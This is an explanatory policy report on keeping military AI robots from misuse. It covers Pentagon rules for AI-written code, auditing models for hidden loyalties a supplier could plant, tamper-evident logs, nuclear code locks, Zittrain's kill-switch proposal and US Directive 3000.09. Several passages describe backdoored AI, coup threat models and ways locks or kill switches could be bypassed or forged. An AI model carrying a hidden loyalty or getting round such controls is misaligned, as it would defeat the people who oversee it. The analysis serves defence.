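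Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require a human to approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They also require teams to record which AI models they used. The rules should catch some mistakes, but one compliant reviewer could apparently approve a harmful change. Reviewers also have to understand what they are approving, since changing one line of code reversed the behaviour of Vanderelst and Winfield's laboratory robot.

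Auditors looking for hidden loyalties need access to the model's weights, its training data, and its training code, including the history of changes to that code. Outside auditors have less reason to overlook a problem, but they may have weaker AI tools than the company they are checking. They also need to check the model again after each major update.

The Pentagon may struggle to provide that kind of continuing oversight. In October 2026 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. The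 survey was small and some projects were at an early stage, but it suggests the Pentagon would need many more people to look for well-hidden tampering.

Buying robots from several suppliers limits what one dishonest supplier can do. If three companies each supply 1,000 robots, a hidden loyalty planted by one company affects only 1,000 robots. But Davidson and colleagues argue that a few battalions can be enough for a coup, and 1,000 robots might be a comparable force. The safeguard therefore works only if the other 2,000 robots would quickly oppose the compromised ones. It also fails if all three companies used the same compromised AI to design their robots, or if all the robots take orders from the same command software.

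Logs would record who gave each order and who changed the code. Designers could make them hard to erase by sending copies to a court, a parliamentary committee and an inspector outside the chain of command. Each entry could also include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which would no longer match if someone altered the earlier entry. A robot out of contact could not send its log until later, and a plotter who could change the logging software might prevent it from making an entry. Even a perfect log would deter only people who expected someone to be able to punish them.

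A leader who wanted to seize power could try to dismantle these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept this but expect many would-be plotters to act only if an easy opportunity arises. Removing several safeguards would also take time and alert the people who benefit from them. These are reasonable arguments for putting safeguards in place early, but they are less reassuring in a war, when a leader could justify removing the safeguards by citing the need for speed.

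### Why nuclear code locks are hard to copy

American nuclear weapons have a lock, called a permissive action link, that prevents their holders from using them alone by requiring specific codes to activate them. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain cited it as a precedent for locking other weapons in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (Scientific American, 2014).

Readers debated the comparison in the comments on *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier. One commenter pointed out that many people have to service nuclear weapons and that an army can't be sure of all of them. Because the commander-in-chief keeps the codes, a disloyal technician or general who has access to a weapon still cannot use it. But the codes do not restrain the person who controls them. A similar lock on robots would help more against a mutinous unit than against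 a head of state.

An army may keep a nuclear weapon locked for decades, but it needs most of its robots regularly. If 5,000 robots each needed a new code for one mission a day, the army would issue about 1.8 million codes a year. If only one code in 100,000 failed, about 18 missions a year would start with a robot that did not work. Officers could not think carefully about 5,000 requests a day. They would probably let a computer approve them, and whoever controlled that computer could then unlock the robots.

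Robots also need frequent software updates to deal with new jamming and enemy equipment, and each update gives someone a chance to weaken or remove the lock. Robots work near the enemy, who can capture and study one, whereas an army can keep its few nuclear weapons under heavy guard.

Another commenter argued that the nuclear locks rely on features peculiar to nuclear weapons, and that most adults with hand tools could bypass a switch on an ordinary explosive. Soldiers could likewise bypass a lock on an armed robot by firing its rifle through a separate trigger. The commenter also said that the nuclear locks made the weapons unreliable, but gave no good evidence.

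A simpler arrangement would be to lock robots in storage and unlock them before a mission. This would stop someone who seized a depot without the unlock codes, but not a commander who got the robots unlocked for a training exercise and then sent them somewhere else.

### Zittrain's case for kill switches in exported weapons

After the Islamic State group captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, Zittrain argued that weapons should have a remote kill switch, like the one that had reduced iPhone thefts. The group had seized enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks, and it used captured weapons against Kurdish forces. The United States then had to bomb equipment it had supplied.

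He suggested that a weapon could stop working on a set date unless it received an authenticated renewal signal from a satellite. The army would routinely renew all its weapons except any that an enemy had stolen. If it renewed them every 30 days, a weapon captured at a random time would work for another 15 days on average. A shorter period would give the captor less time, but would also make it easier for an enemy to disable the army's weapons by jamming the signal.

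The simplest version would give the off switch to the army that bought the weapons. Zittrain also considered leaving it with the country that sold them, which he said would turn weapons into "a service rather than a product". His third option was to let the UN Security Council vote on using it, though he expected vetoes to block most attempts.

Zittrain raised several objections himself. An enemy might hack the switch. Many buyers might go elsewhere, although some might have no other willing seller. Exporters might sell more weapons because they trusted the switches, and everyone would be worse off if the switches then proved easy to bypass.

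Commenters on Schneier's post argued these points more forcefully. One asked which country would buy weapons that the United States could disarm at will. Another predicted that an enemy who captured a weapon would learn to remove the switch, and that someone would eventually forge the signal and disable weapons during a battle, after which soldiers would remove the switches themselves. Most of the commenters were anonymous, so their authority is weak, but later events fit their reasoning. A rumour of a kill switch in the F-35 alarmed buyers in 2025, and soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have removed DJI's limits from their drones.

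The proposal makes most sense for a complex weapon that cannot work without its original software. The owner could hold the off switch to avoid depending on a foreign government, but its commanders would still be free to use the weapons and could disable those of rival units.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. NSPM-11 required the defense secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year, according to CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No replacement appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. But the Pentagon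 could have approved a new one without announcing it, as it did with its targeting guidance in April.

The directive has requirements on all three of the main ways to interfere with a robot weapon:

| Subject | Requirement in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised control | Designers must provide cybersecurity suited to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause, and the armed forces must keep checking whether changes call for new tests |
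| Tampering | Hardware and software must have suitable anti-tamper mechanisms, and testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features |
| Deactivation | Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the armed forces must be able to disengage or deactivate a weapon with an AI system that shows unintended behaviour |

If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Most weapons that select and attack targets on their own need approval from three senior officials before full development and from three before use. A later version needs new approval if its algorithms have changed too much for the earlier approval to cover it. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

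These rules deal mainly with accidents and outsiders. Commanders must follow the law of war, but the directive doesn't require a robot to refuse an illegal order or several people to approve each change to its code. Someone who misuses valid authority is not an "unauthorised party". The directive also sensibly requires the armed forces to be able to reprogram these weapons quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour, but an insider could use the same ability to introduce harmful behaviour.

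NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no vendor or adversary can disable, degrade or modify an AI system in use without the federal government's knowledge and approval, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government. This rule would protect the government from a supplier with a hidden off switch, but it would not prevent a senior official from approving a harmful change.
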